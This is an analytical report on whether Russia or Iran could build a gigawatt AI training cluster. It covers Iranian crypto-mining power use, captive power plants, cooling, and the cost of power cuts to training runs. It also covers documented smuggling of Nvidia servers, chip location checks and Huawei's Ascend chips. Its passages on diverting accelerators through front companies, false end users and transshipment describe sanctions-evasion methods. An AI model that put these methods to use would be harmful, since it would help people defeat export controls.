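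Licensing made it easy for the government to switch miners off. It ordered licensed centres to stop from May to September 2021 and again the following winter. In June 2022 it announced that it would cut power to all 118 licensed centres, the third halt in a year, according to Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges*. These bans freed little power, because the 50 centres licensed in 2021 together drew only 209 MW.

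The best-known farm, at Rafsanjan in Kerman province, stood beside high-voltage lines and drew 175 MW, according to Iran International. A gigawatt cluster would draw almost six times as much. When blackouts hit several cities in January 2021, local people demonstrated and the provincial governor closed the farm for about three months. By April, IranWire reported, Rafsanjan's member of parliament was announcing that it would reopen because Chinese investors had put in money that "should not be lost". The province had gained no new electricity supply in the meantime, so the investors' interests seem to have outweighed the protesters' objections.

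### How much power the miners take

Tavanir estimated in July 2025 that illegal cryptocurrency mining drew nearly 2,000 MW, or 15–20% of the power deficit. Its best evidence was a 2,400 MW fall in national demand during an internet cut in that summer's conflict with Israel. Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. But the fighting must also have closed offices and workshops, so the miners can hardly account for all of it.

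Hashrate Index, which estimates bitcoin mining by country, gives a much lower figure. Iran had 9 exahashes per second at the start of 2026, according to ForkLog. An exahash is a million terahashes, and a terahash is a trillion of the guesses that miners' machines make. Fairly modern machines use 25 to 35 joules per terahash:

9,000,000 terahashes per second × 25–35 joules = 225–315 MW

The 2,000 MW figure would be right only if Iranian machines used about 220 joules per terahash, more than twice as much as a good machine from 2016. Hidden miners explain part of the gap. The head of a licensed mining company said in Naharnet (2024) that they use virtual private networks to mask their location and spread machines across rented flats. The real load before the 2026 war was probably between 300 MW and 2,000 MW, and more likely in the lower half of that range.

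### The Revolutionary Guards and free electricity

Many Iranians suspect that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the country's most powerful military force, runs some of the largest cryptocurrency mining farms. According to IranWire, the 2025 budget exempted all Guard bases and many centres of its Basij militia from paying for electricity. An activist in the mining business argued in IranWire that ordinary people and private companies could not get enough power to run and cool so many machines.

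That shows a motive and an opportunity, but it is weak proof. Ehsan Norouzi, an Iranian journalist who has written about mining on free electricity, told CoinDesk that nobody had shown that all the institutions with free power were mining. The Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government, gives a harsher account in *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*, arguing that the state's turn to cryptocurrency worsened the energy crisis and strengthened the Guards. Regardless of who owns the mining farms, a cluster on a Guard base would have free power and a protector that the licensed miners lacked.

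### What enforcement achieved

By around the start of 2021, the authorities had seized 45,000 illegal cryptocurrency mining machines, which used 95 MW. By March 2025 the total was 240,000 machines and 800 MW, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*, but Tavanir estimated that another 700,000 were still running. By that estimate, several years of raids had removed about a quarter of the machines. Rewards for informants rose from $725 in late 2024 to as much as $2,300 in mid-2025.

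The war reduced bitcoin mining in Iran more than the police did. Iran lost about 7 of its 9 exahashes per second between January and April 2026, which Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes to the conflict. The price of bitcoin also fell by about half, which must have contributed, since it made older machines unprofitable everywhere. Officials were still complaining about illegal miners in June, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). ПРАЙМ reported that on 2 December parliament approved an article that would make unauthorized miners pay two to four times the cost of the energy they used. They would also lose their equipment, and repeat offenders could go to prison.

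### Why a cluster is harder to protect than a mining farm

Even on the lowest estimate, cryptocurrency miners in Iran drew hundreds of megawatts of cheap power through years of blackouts. Most ran their computers in small groups that were hard to find, and a raid on one flat left the rest running. A training cluster has to keep its accelerators close together on a fast network, so a gigawatt cluster could not be hidden in this way.

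Miners also tolerate interruptions. A mining farm can cut its load within minutes, as *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025) notes, and it loses only the income from the time it is off, while an interrupted training run also loses work. But a training cluster needs no outside connection once the data is on site, so an internet shutdown like the one that stopped the miners in 2025 would not stop a training run.

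### A power station of its own

The obvious way to keep a cluster off the public grid is to build it a captive plant, as Iran's steelmakers have done for most of their supply. Iran has an advantage over Russia here, because the turbine maker Mapna has equipped many of the country's gas plants and can make replacement blades at home. Its 185 MW turbine loses about 15% of its output at 40°C, and a steam turbine adds half as much again:

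185 MW × 0.85 × 1.5 = about 236 MW

1,000 MW ÷ 236 MW = 4.2, so five turbines running

With no grid connection, the plant would need about seven generating units to cover one breakdown and one overhaul at the same time. At $800 per kilowatt of rated capacity, they would cost about $1.6 billion, roughly what Iran's Energy Ministry spent on all power plants in the eighteen months to February 2026.

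The turbines a captive plant would use matter more than the money it would cost. Unless Mapna has spare capacity that no one else can pay for, every turbine it delivers to the cluster is one the grid does not get, and the plant would do nothing to shorten blackouts. Mapna may have such capacity, given how badly the state pays its power producers. The government has sent scarce equipment elsewhere for political reasons before. Under Abbas Aliabadi, now energy minister, Mapna invested in a large power plant at Latakia in Syria while the grid at home was deteriorating, according to IranWire.

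A good combined-cycle plant would burn the same 1.6 bcm of gas a year as in Russia. At the 38% efficiency typical of Iranian plants, the cluster would need over 40% more:

8.76 TWh ÷ 0.38 = 23 TWh of heat, or 2.3 bcm of gas a year

Iran exported 15.4 bcm of gas in 2025, as Khatinoglu notes, so it could supply the cluster by giving up between a tenth and a seventh of its exports. At 20 US cents per cubic metre, that would cost $320–460 million a year in lost sales. Supplying the cluster would be harder in January, when officials would have to keep sending it gas while homes went cold.

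Iran flares far more gas than a gigawatt of computing would need, but using it at one large site would be difficult. The country burns off about 20 bcm a year, mostly gas that comes up with oil in the south-west, and only Russia flares more. Generating a gigawatt at the efficiency of an ordinary Iranian power plant would take little more than a tenth of that. But the gas comes from many separate flares, often at low pressure and full of corrosive hydrogen sulphide, so someone would have to collect, clean and compress it before a large turbine could use it. Crusoe, the builder of Stargate Abilene, began by running bitcoin miners on flared gas in American oil fields, with small generators beside the wells. That method supplies a few megawatts at each site, and many such sites could not easily be combined into one large cluster.

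The supply would also rise and fall with oil production, because if the American blockade forces Iran to close wells, the gas from those wells stops too. The south is a dangerous place to build. In July 2026, after American strikes on energy sites there, the Energy Ministry asked people to switch off air conditioners at peak hours, according to Naharnet's *Iran urges citizens to cut electricity use after US strikes* (2026).

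### Heat and water

At an overhead ratio of 1.4, the site has to remove about 714 MW of heat from its computers. The cheapest method in a dry climate is to evaporate water, and each litre carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours:

714,000 kW ÷ 0.67 kWh per litre = about 1.07 million litres an hour

That is nearly 26 million litres a day, as much as a city of 130,000 people would use at 200 litres each. Iran is poorly placed to supply it. In November 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian warned that Tehran might have to be evacuated if the drought continued.

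Air-cooled chillers use almost no water but a lot of electricity. If they remove three units of heat per unit of electricity on a very hot day, they would need about 240 MW for this site. The overhead ratio already allows for most of that, so the gigawatt would still be enough, but about a quarter of it would go to cooling on the days when the grid is weakest. Nvidia's newest racks would need much less chilling, but a sanctioned buyer is more likely to have older machines that need cool air.

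A site near Tabriz, in the north-west, would avoid the worst of the heat, and the export pipeline to Turkey passes through the area. But Tabriz is about 1,350 metres above sea level, and the thinner air would reduce the turbines' output by roughly 15%, about as much as the heat does in the south. A cluster on the Gulf coast could use seawater, but it would be within easy reach of the US Navy.

### What power cuts do to a training run

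Large training runs stop often even when the power supply is perfect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 490,000 H100s would have a fault every six minutes. Its operators would need spare servers ready to take over and very frequent checkpoints (saved copies of the model and its training state).

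A power cut is worse than a broken chip because it stops everything at once and erases any checkpoints held in the servers' memory. The operators must restart the cooling and the network, test the servers, replace those that do not restart, and load the last checkpoint from storage. If this takes an hour and a half and the cluster saves to storage every half hour, an average cut destroys 15 minutes of work, and a two-hour cut loses 3.75 hours of training in total. The last column of the table spreads the site's $30 billion cost over five years and assumes the pattern lasts all year.

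| Pattern of cuts | Training time lost | Value of idle equipment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours, three times a week (Tehran, late November 2026) | 7% | $0.4 billion |
| Two hours every day | 16% | $0.9 billion |
| Two whole days a week (the July limits on factories, if total) | 31% | $1.8 billion |

So regular power cuts would make a training run slower and more expensive, but not impossible. If the grid company kept to a timetable, the operators could save a checkpoint just before each cut and lose even less work.

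Unlike announced power cuts, voltage dips come without warning. A server's power supply can typically keep it running through an interruption of about a fiftieth of a second. A longer dip can switch off thousands of servers and trip the chillers, and restarting them would take almost as long as after a two-hour cut.

Batteries solve most of this at a bearable price. At an illustrative $150 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to run the whole site for two hours would cost about $300 million, less than one year of the losses in the table's first row. They would also protect a captive plant from sudden swings in demand. The accelerators pause together to exchange results, so their demand can jump by many megawatts within a second, faster than a few isolated turbines can follow.

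They would not keep the site running through a week without gas. The site would need about 400 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, plus spares, burning roughly 6 million litres a day. Delivering that fuel would take about 200 tanker lorries daily, in the same cold weeks when power stations are competing for diesel.

### How large a load Iran could protect

Iran supplied 175 MW to a single computing site at Rafsanjan in 2021, when its power shortages were milder, but within months it lost control of the politics around the site. A site on a military base with free power and no public address might do better, but it would depend on the same damaged grid. With Rafsanjan as a starting point, 100 to 200 MW seems a fair limit for a cluster that relies on the grid, with batteries and some diesel as backup.

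One Mapna combined-cycle block, with two gas turbines and one steam turbine, would raise that a little. It would produce about 470 MW at 40°C, but only about 236 MW counts as firm power, because losing one gas turbine would also halve the steam output. Generating 236 MW at Iranian efficiency would take about 1.5 million cubic metres of gas a day, which officials could supply in most winters without cutting off a city.

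Each further turbine would add about 236 MW, so Iran could technically reach a gigawatt by adding more. But it would have to give seven turbines to one customer while the country is almost 14 GW short of power, and then defend them. While the war lasts, Iran could plausibly protect at most about 250 MW. That would run about 120,000 H100s, allowing two kilowatts of power station output for each.

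## How many smuggled accelerators reach Russia and Iran

Neither Russia nor Iran makes accelerators that could train a large model, so both have to import them, and the United States forbids nearly all sales of them to either country. In October 2026 a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in state systems and critical infrastructure because there are no domestic ones, according to the Russian technology news site CNews.

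The best-documented smuggling route brought Russia about 8,900 accelerators in 2024, less than 2% of the number in a gigawatt training cluster of 490,000 H100s. There is too little public information about Iran for even a rough count.

### How diversion works

Most smuggled accelerators are first sold legally. A front company with a plausible business orders servers in a country that is allowed to receive them. The paperwork names a false end user, a customer who will never take delivery. A broker in a third country then forwards the servers to the real buyer, a step called transshipment. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes this pattern in American prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Shipments to China often pass through Malaysia or Thailand, and shipments to Russia through Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

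Export controls work best at the first sale, when the maker can refuse. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 in the name of buyers in Thailand, intending to send them to China. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

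After the first sale, the maker sees much less of where its hardware goes, and the resale may be legal where it happens. India does not take part in Western sanctions, so an Indian company can sell an American server to Russia without breaking Indian law, even when the sale violates US sanctions. Russian law allows the server in as a parallel import.

### The Indian servers

Between April and August 2024 Shreya Life Sciences, a mid-sized Indian pharmaceutical company, sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia. Bloomberg News found the shipments in trade records, and TechSpot gives the main figures. The servers cost $260,000 each on average, or about $290 million in all. Records for 998 of them list H100s. The other 113 may have held H100s or AMD's rival accelerator, the MI300X.

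Each server holds eight accelerators:

998 × 8 = 7,984 documented H100s

1,111 × 8 = 8,888 accelerators in all

At two kilowatts of power station output for each chip, the whole shipment would need about 18 MW. A gigawatt cluster of H100s would take about 55 such deals:

490,000 ÷ 8,888 = 55

A cluster of 330,000 Blackwell chips would take 37 deals, but these chips are newer and harder to get. The Indian deliveries took five months. At that pace, 55 deals in a row would take 23 years, and they would cost about $16 billion.

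The servers came from Malaysia, which shipped 1,407 of this model to India between March and August 2024. Shreya sent Russia a number equal to almost four-fifths of that total. The company, founded in Moscow in 1995, sold only $22 million worth of medicines to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024. The servers it sent were worth 13 times as much, a mismatch that someone checking its orders might have questioned.

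Sanctions on the Russian buyers did not stop the trade. Shreya first sold computers to Lanprint, a Moscow trading company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*. After the United States sanctioned Lanprint and another customer, Shreya switched to two unsanctioned companies. The larger one was founded in January 2023, and its director had previously run small tourism businesses. Shreya and a second Indian company at the same Mumbai address together exported $434 million of high-tech goods to Russia from February 2022 onwards.

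The United States sanctioned Shreya itself in October 2024. The trade records end at the two Russian trading companies, so the public still doesn't know who runs the servers. They may be in one place or scattered among dozens of customers, and some may have gone on to China, where buyers were also short of H100s.

### Whether the supply has collapsed

Russia now appears to get far fewer accelerators than it did in 2024. GPU servers arriving by parallel import fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and delivery times grew from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). If "dozens" means at most 100 servers with eight accelerators each, Russia received no more than 800 accelerators this way in 2026, and at that rate it would need over 600 years to equip a gigawatt cluster.

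The figures come from Kodik, which CNews lists under the Russian AI company Архитех ИИ. No customs data, sample or method behind them seems to be public. CNews also tagged the item with Oberon, a Russian IT company. Five days later Oberon told CNews that the shortage of GPU servers was making customers more interested in modular data centres, which can be started up quickly and expanded in stages (CNews' *Oberon* (2026)). Oberon therefore seems to have a commercial reason to stress the shortage, and the Kodik figures should not be treated as a neutral count.

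The 2024 half of the comparison is believable. Shreya alone delivered more than a thousand GPU servers in five months, and Russia imported 35,000 servers of all kinds that year, according to figures from the business outlet RBC cited in The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*. A few thousand GPU servers would fit easily within that total.

Some evidence also supports a fall since then. The industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said that parallel imports of all goods fell by nearly half in 2025 (The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026)). Officials and analysts blamed tighter government controls and disruption at the borders. A second Russian seller said in October 2026 that GPU servers were becoming scarce, but blamed rising demand for AI (CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026)). A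 fall by half is much smaller than a fall from thousands to dozens.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2025–2026, Selectel, a large Russian cloud company, added the H200, H100 and RTX 6000 Pro to the GPUs it rents out. It did not give quantities, and a cloud company can advertise a model after buying only a few. Itglobal.com, the international cloud arm of the Russian group ITG, expanded its GPU cluster fivefold, according to CNews' *Itglobal.com расширил GPU-инфраструктуру на фоне роста спроса на ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026), but those machines may well be outside Russia.

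Total server deliveries do not show whether fewer GPU servers reached Russia. In July 2026 CNews reported that Russia had received as many servers as a year earlier, while spending had risen by 30% to 180 billion roubles because memory and storage had become much more expensive. Losing a few thousand GPU servers would cut the total by perhaps a tenth, and extra ordinary servers could have offset that loss. Demand has not disappeared. Companies ran 16.7% more tenders for servers and backup power supplies on one large trading platform in the first ten months of 2026, and the manufacturer Fplus said that demand for GPUs remained high (Коммерсантъ's *В 2026 году закупки серверов выросли на 16,7%* (2026)).

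Kodik's figure also covers only one channel. It would miss servers imported under a false description, and probably Chinese accelerators sold with their maker's consent. Russian imports of Nvidia-class servers have very likely fallen substantially since 2024, but the claim that they fell by more than 95% comes from a single source with a stake in the matter.

### What Russia already has

Russia's publicly known AI clusters are small and mostly date from before the 2022 invasion. In June 2023, Russia had seven machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Shilov's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*. The internet company Yandex owned three and the state-controlled bank Sber owned two.

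Shilov describes the largest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, as having 1,592 "nodes" (servers) with A100 accelerators. The machine's measured speed shows that the number must refer to chips:

21,530 teraflops ÷ 1,592 = 13.5 teraflops each

Yandex's Chervonenkis has 1,592 A100 accelerators in 199 servers. Its TOP500 result works out to 13.5 teraflops (trillion calculations per second, at the high precision the TOP500 uses) for each of the 1,592. That is normal for one A100, which can reach at most 19.5 teraflops, but far too low for a server with eight of them, which can reach about 156. Counting the 1,592 as servers would overstate the machine's accelerators eightfold, at about 12,700.

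The table gives rounded counts for the other Yandex and Sber machines. An A100 is worth about 0.32 H100-equivalents.

| System | Owner | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100 | 500 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | about 1,100 A100 | 350 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | about 1,090 A100 | 340 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | about 790 A100 | 250 |
| Christofari | Sber | about 1,200 V100 (a 2017 design) | under 80 |

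The remaining two, at Moscow State University and the telecoms company MTS, are much smaller. All five together have the computing power of about 1,500 H100s, and the Indian servers would have about six times that.

Nobody has published a full count of what arrived after 2022, and sanctioned companies have good reason to keep new machines out of public rankings. A rough estimate is 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents. The low end counts the five clusters plus the Indian servers. The high end assumes that Russia imported 3,500 GPU servers in 2024, each with eight H100-class chips, which would be 28,000 accelerators and bring the total to about 30,000. Many GPU servers have fewer or weaker chips, so the true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of the range. It may also have fallen since, because drones hit three Yandex data centres in October 2026.

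Even 30,000 H100-equivalents would be only 6% of a gigawatt cluster of H100s. These chips also belong to many owners, who use them for search, banking, speech recognition and other services. The government could seize them and move them to one site, but that would shut down much of the country's existing AI industry.

A Russian group called Trusted Infrastructure proposed building up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Shilov puts the cost at about $6 billion at the prices of the time. Ten supercomputers of the larger size would hold 150,000 accelerators, less than a third of what a gigawatt site needs.

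### The thin record on Iran

No well-documented case shows even a thousand advanced accelerators reaching Iran. American prosecutors have brought many cases over electronics for Iranian drones and missiles. In December 2024, for example, they charged two men over navigation technology used in a drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Nearly all the recent prosecutions over large shipments of Nvidia servers concern China.

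Universities provide most of the other evidence. In 2007 Amirkabir University in Tehran announced a supercomputer built from 216 AMD processors, although American law already banned their sale to Iran. AMD said it had not authorized any shipment. The same university opened a larger machine, Simorgh, in May 2021, and officials gave its speed as 0.56 petaflops (560 teraflops). At the 13.5 teraflops that each chip in Chervonenkis achieves, about 41 A100s could match it:

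560 teraflops ÷ 13.5 teraflops = 41

The two speeds may come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Iran's flagship university computer was tiny by the standards of AI training. Iran has probably bought better chips since, at least in small numbers. An accelerator fits in a suitcase, and Iranian traders have been bringing American electronics through Dubai and Turkey for decades. A national stock of a few hundred to a few thousand accelerators would fit the evidence, but so would almost any other small number. A secret military purchase could also be larger than anything in the public record.

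Bitcoin mining gives the best reason to take Iranian smuggling seriously. The illegal mining machines that officials had seized or believed were running totaled over a million by the summer of 2025. Even if that total was several times too high, Iranians had imported about as many machines as a gigawatt cluster has accelerators.

But mining machines are far easier to get than accelerators. Chinese companies make most of them and are allowed to sell them almost anywhere, and a used one can cost a few hundred dollars. Thousands of Iranians each bought a few. An H100 costs $32,500 (one-eighth of the price of a Shreya server), as much as dozens of used miners, and only a few manufacturers sell complete servers. The American blockade has also made deliveries harder, since large shipments now have to come by air or over a land border.

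### How much larger the flow to China is

Smugglers have moved far more accelerators to China than to Russia. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They charged him with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Gerut reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro as a defendant.

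Other cases are closer in size to the Indian deal. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, nearly twice as many as Shreya sent to Russia. Smaller schemes are also common. A sham property company in Florida allegedly shipped 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand.

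C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, searched trade and procurement records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly six months for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS believes these findings almost certainly understate the real flow, because it counted only chips that documents mention explicitly.

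According to the same C4ADS report, Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The report examines who ultimately owns Megaspeed and whether they have ties to China, but it does not show that the company diverted this hardware.

The table converts these sums into accelerators at $32,500 each. Newer chips cost more, so the larger totals probably overstate the number of chips.

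| Flow | Value | Accelerators | Share of a gigawatt of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments and purchases traced by C4ADS | $15 million | about 460 | 0.1% |
| Shreya to Russia, 2024 | $290 million | 8,888 | 1.8% |
| Four American cases described by Faisal | $974 million | 30,000 | 6% |
| Alleged Supermicro scheme | $2.5 billion | 77,000 | 16% |
| All Megaspeed imports, 2022–2025, legal or not | $4.6 billion | 142,000 | 29% |

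Russia would need more than six schemes the size of the alleged Supermicro one to fill a gigawatt site. All the servers that Megaspeed imported over four years would fill less than a third of it.

### Whether Russia or Iran could match it

Russia already smuggles other electronics on a large scale. It imported $8.8 billion worth of materials for military production in the first ten months of 2023, according to a US Senate report that Gerut cites. At that rate, buying $16 billion worth of accelerators would take about a year and a half. Ukrainian officials found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, and 72% of them were American. Russia also uses a network of shell companies, many of which The Insider found in Hong Kong, and it can replace them as fast as the United States sanctions them.

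Most of those goods are much easier to buy than H100s. Cruise missiles often use the same cheap chips as cars and washing machines, and thousands of distributors sell them. Only a few server makers sell accelerators in bulk, and they know how many each customer has ordered. The Indian case worked partly because 1,111 servers were a small part of Dell's sales, which would not be true of an order for 61,000.

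China also has advantages that Russia and Iran lack. Its technology companies can pay almost any price, and it is close to the factories and ports that handle the servers. A broker in Singapore can probably find a Chinese buyer more easily than a Russian one, and with less risk that a bank will block the payment. If China joined an AI treaty and cut its purchases, some of the smuggled supply might become available to Russia, though Chinese officials would then also want to close the routes.

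Those routes were already narrowing in November 2026. EconoTimes reports that new American rules require a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. Nvidia then told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The halt may be temporary, but it covers Malaysia, which supplied the servers in the Indian deal.

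Enforcement is likely to grow too. The Trump administration has asked for 1,077 positions at the Commerce Department's export control bureau in 2027, about double the present workforce. David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, expects the bureau to place agents in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. He also said that cases with a link to China are the top priority, so Russian buyers might get slightly less attention. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials have found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

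Hundreds of thousands of H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not let them into mainland China, according to CNews. That stock is large enough to substantially increase the number of accelerators reaching Russia, and many of Russia's suppliers have their shell companies in Hong Kong. A few thousand H200s could plausibly be smuggled from there to Russia. Russia could probably get most of them only if Beijing wanted it to, because the Chinese buyers want the chips themselves and would risk their future American licences by reselling them.

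Russia might manage two or three deals the size of the Indian one in a good year, or roughly 18,000 to 27,000 accelerators, if the state paid for them and a transit country ignored the shipments. In 2026 it probably got far fewer. For Iran, which is poorer and under blockade, even one such deal would be a remarkable success.

### Spare parts and service

An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service for diverted systems. The buyer of a smuggled server therefore cannot return a faulty accelerator under warranty or call an engineer when the network stops working. Russian engineers can solve many such problems themselves, and the basic software is easy to copy, so they can manage a few hundred servers without the maker's support.

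It becomes serious at a larger scale because chips fail. If only 2% of the accelerators in a gigawatt cluster failed for good each year, the operator would need about 9,800 replacements:

490,000 × 0.02 = 9,800

That is more than the whole Indian deal every year, just to maintain the same capacity. The operator could buy extra servers at the start and use them for parts, but it would have to smuggle in those accelerators too.

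Parts from the grey market are also unreliable. According to a 2022 report cited by TechSpot, 40% of the chips Russia was buying through Chinese grey-market sellers were defective. Sellers now pass off reprogrammed components as genuine, and these fail only under heavy load, according to www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026). Training an AI model keeps every part under heavy load for weeks.

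Russia has made the shortage of parts worse with its own rules. On 27 May 2026 the Industry Ministry stopped allowing parallel imports of computers and storage devices from 20 brands, including Samsung, Hynix, Intel and HPE, presumably to protect Russian manufacturers (www1.ru's *Russian Ministry of Industry and Trade narrows import* (2026)). CNews reported that by October memory and other equipment were in short supply, data centres were the most affected, and officials were urgently considering exemptions. A presidential project could get an exemption from this ban quickly, but it could not get an American export licence as quickly.

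### Why the newest systems are harder to divert

The servers that Shreya sold are fairly easy to resell. Each one weighs a little over 100 kilograms, fits into a standard rack and uses fans for cooling, and buyers can install as few or as many as they need.

Nvidia's current top systems are built as whole racks. A rack of 72 accelerators weighs about 1.4 tonnes and works only with liquid cooling. Thousands of copper cables join the accelerators so they work almost like a single giant chip. Smugglers could take a rack apart and ship it in pieces, but someone at the destination would have to rebuild and test it without the maker's help. The Nvidia spokesperson called unlawful diversion of such large systems "a recipe for failure". Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to avoid stricter controls, but the technical point is sound.

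A gigawatt site would need about 4,600 of these racks. Few customers order that many, so the maker would normally know where the racks were going and often send engineers to help install them. A front company would need to show a real building with hundreds of megawatts of power and cooling. Smugglers serving Russia or Iran will therefore probably keep to eight-chip servers, which leaves the host with older accelerators.

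Networking the servers would also be difficult. A cluster of 61,000 servers needs many thousands of fast switches and hundreds of thousands of optical cables. Smuggled servers tend to arrive in batches with different chips and network cards, and the slowest batch would slow down the rest.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to add a way to check the location of export-controlled chips and to tell the government if they learn that a chip has been diverted. In May 2026, Gerut listed it among eight bills on AI and export controls then before Congress.

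The simplest method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time taken sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a computer in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, in a few milliseconds, but from Moscow, some 8,400 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 84 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key.

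Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025. The company has strongly opposed a "kill switch" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, arguing that hackers could use it too.

Location checks would not affect chips already in Russia or Iran, or stop new ones from working there. A training cluster can run without an outside connection, so its owner could choose never to respond to the checks. The checks would mainly help expose front companies. If 1,000 servers sold to a firm in Malaysia did not respond, the maker could refuse the firm's next order and investigators would know to visit it.

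This would matter a great deal for a gigawatt site, which would need dozens of large deals over several years. A smuggler who needs only one shipment can survive being exposed afterward, but one who needs 55 cannot survive being exposed after the first. A rule that made chips stop working unless they passed a regular check would be far stronger, but it would also give every foreign customer a reason to prefer another supplier.

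## Chinese chips and Chinese customers

China is the only country outside the American-led export controls that makes accelerators in large numbers. Its leading maker is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company. A gigawatt site would take about three-quarters of the training chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, and China's own internet companies are already competing for them. A sale that large would therefore need the Chinese government's support.

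### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's main chips in 2026 are the Ascend 910C, from 2025, and the newer Ascend 950. The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. According to Epoch AI, it does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100.

The older 910C is actually faster on paper. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs and 1,070,000 950s in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. That implies a value for each 910C:

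880,000 − (1,070,000 × 0.5) = 345,000

345,000 ÷ 430,000 = 0.8 H100-equivalents

The 950 is slower because it contains less silicon. Many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. For the 950, Huawei relies mostly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process leaves more defects. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

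Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 holds 384 of the company's 910C chips in 16 racks and draws roughly 560 kilowatts, or about 1,458 watts per chip. An H100 needs almost the same power, so a gigawatt site would hold about 490,000 of either chip. The 950's power draw is less certain. It has about 60% as much processor silicon as the 910C, and 1,000 watts, including its share of the server and network, is a reasonable guess.

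| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chips per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 490,000 | 490,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 490,000 | 390,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 710,000 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 710,000 | 360,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as at Abilene | 2.6 | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 330,000 | 850,000 |

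A Russian or Iranian site would need more than two gigawatts of Huawei chips to match one gigawatt of Blackwells, and the real gap is probably wider. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, a gigawatt of 910Cs would do the work of fewer than 300,000 H100s.

Much of the gap between the chips' rated and actual performance comes from software. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades correcting CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, in response to demanding customers. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much harder to work with. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training on Ascend is possible, though. Huawei reported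 in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its chips, but a gigawatt site would have to keep at least 80 times as many working together.

Huawei is strongest in networking. It makes up for weak chips by connecting many more of them at high speed, and it plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. Distant chips in such a system have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

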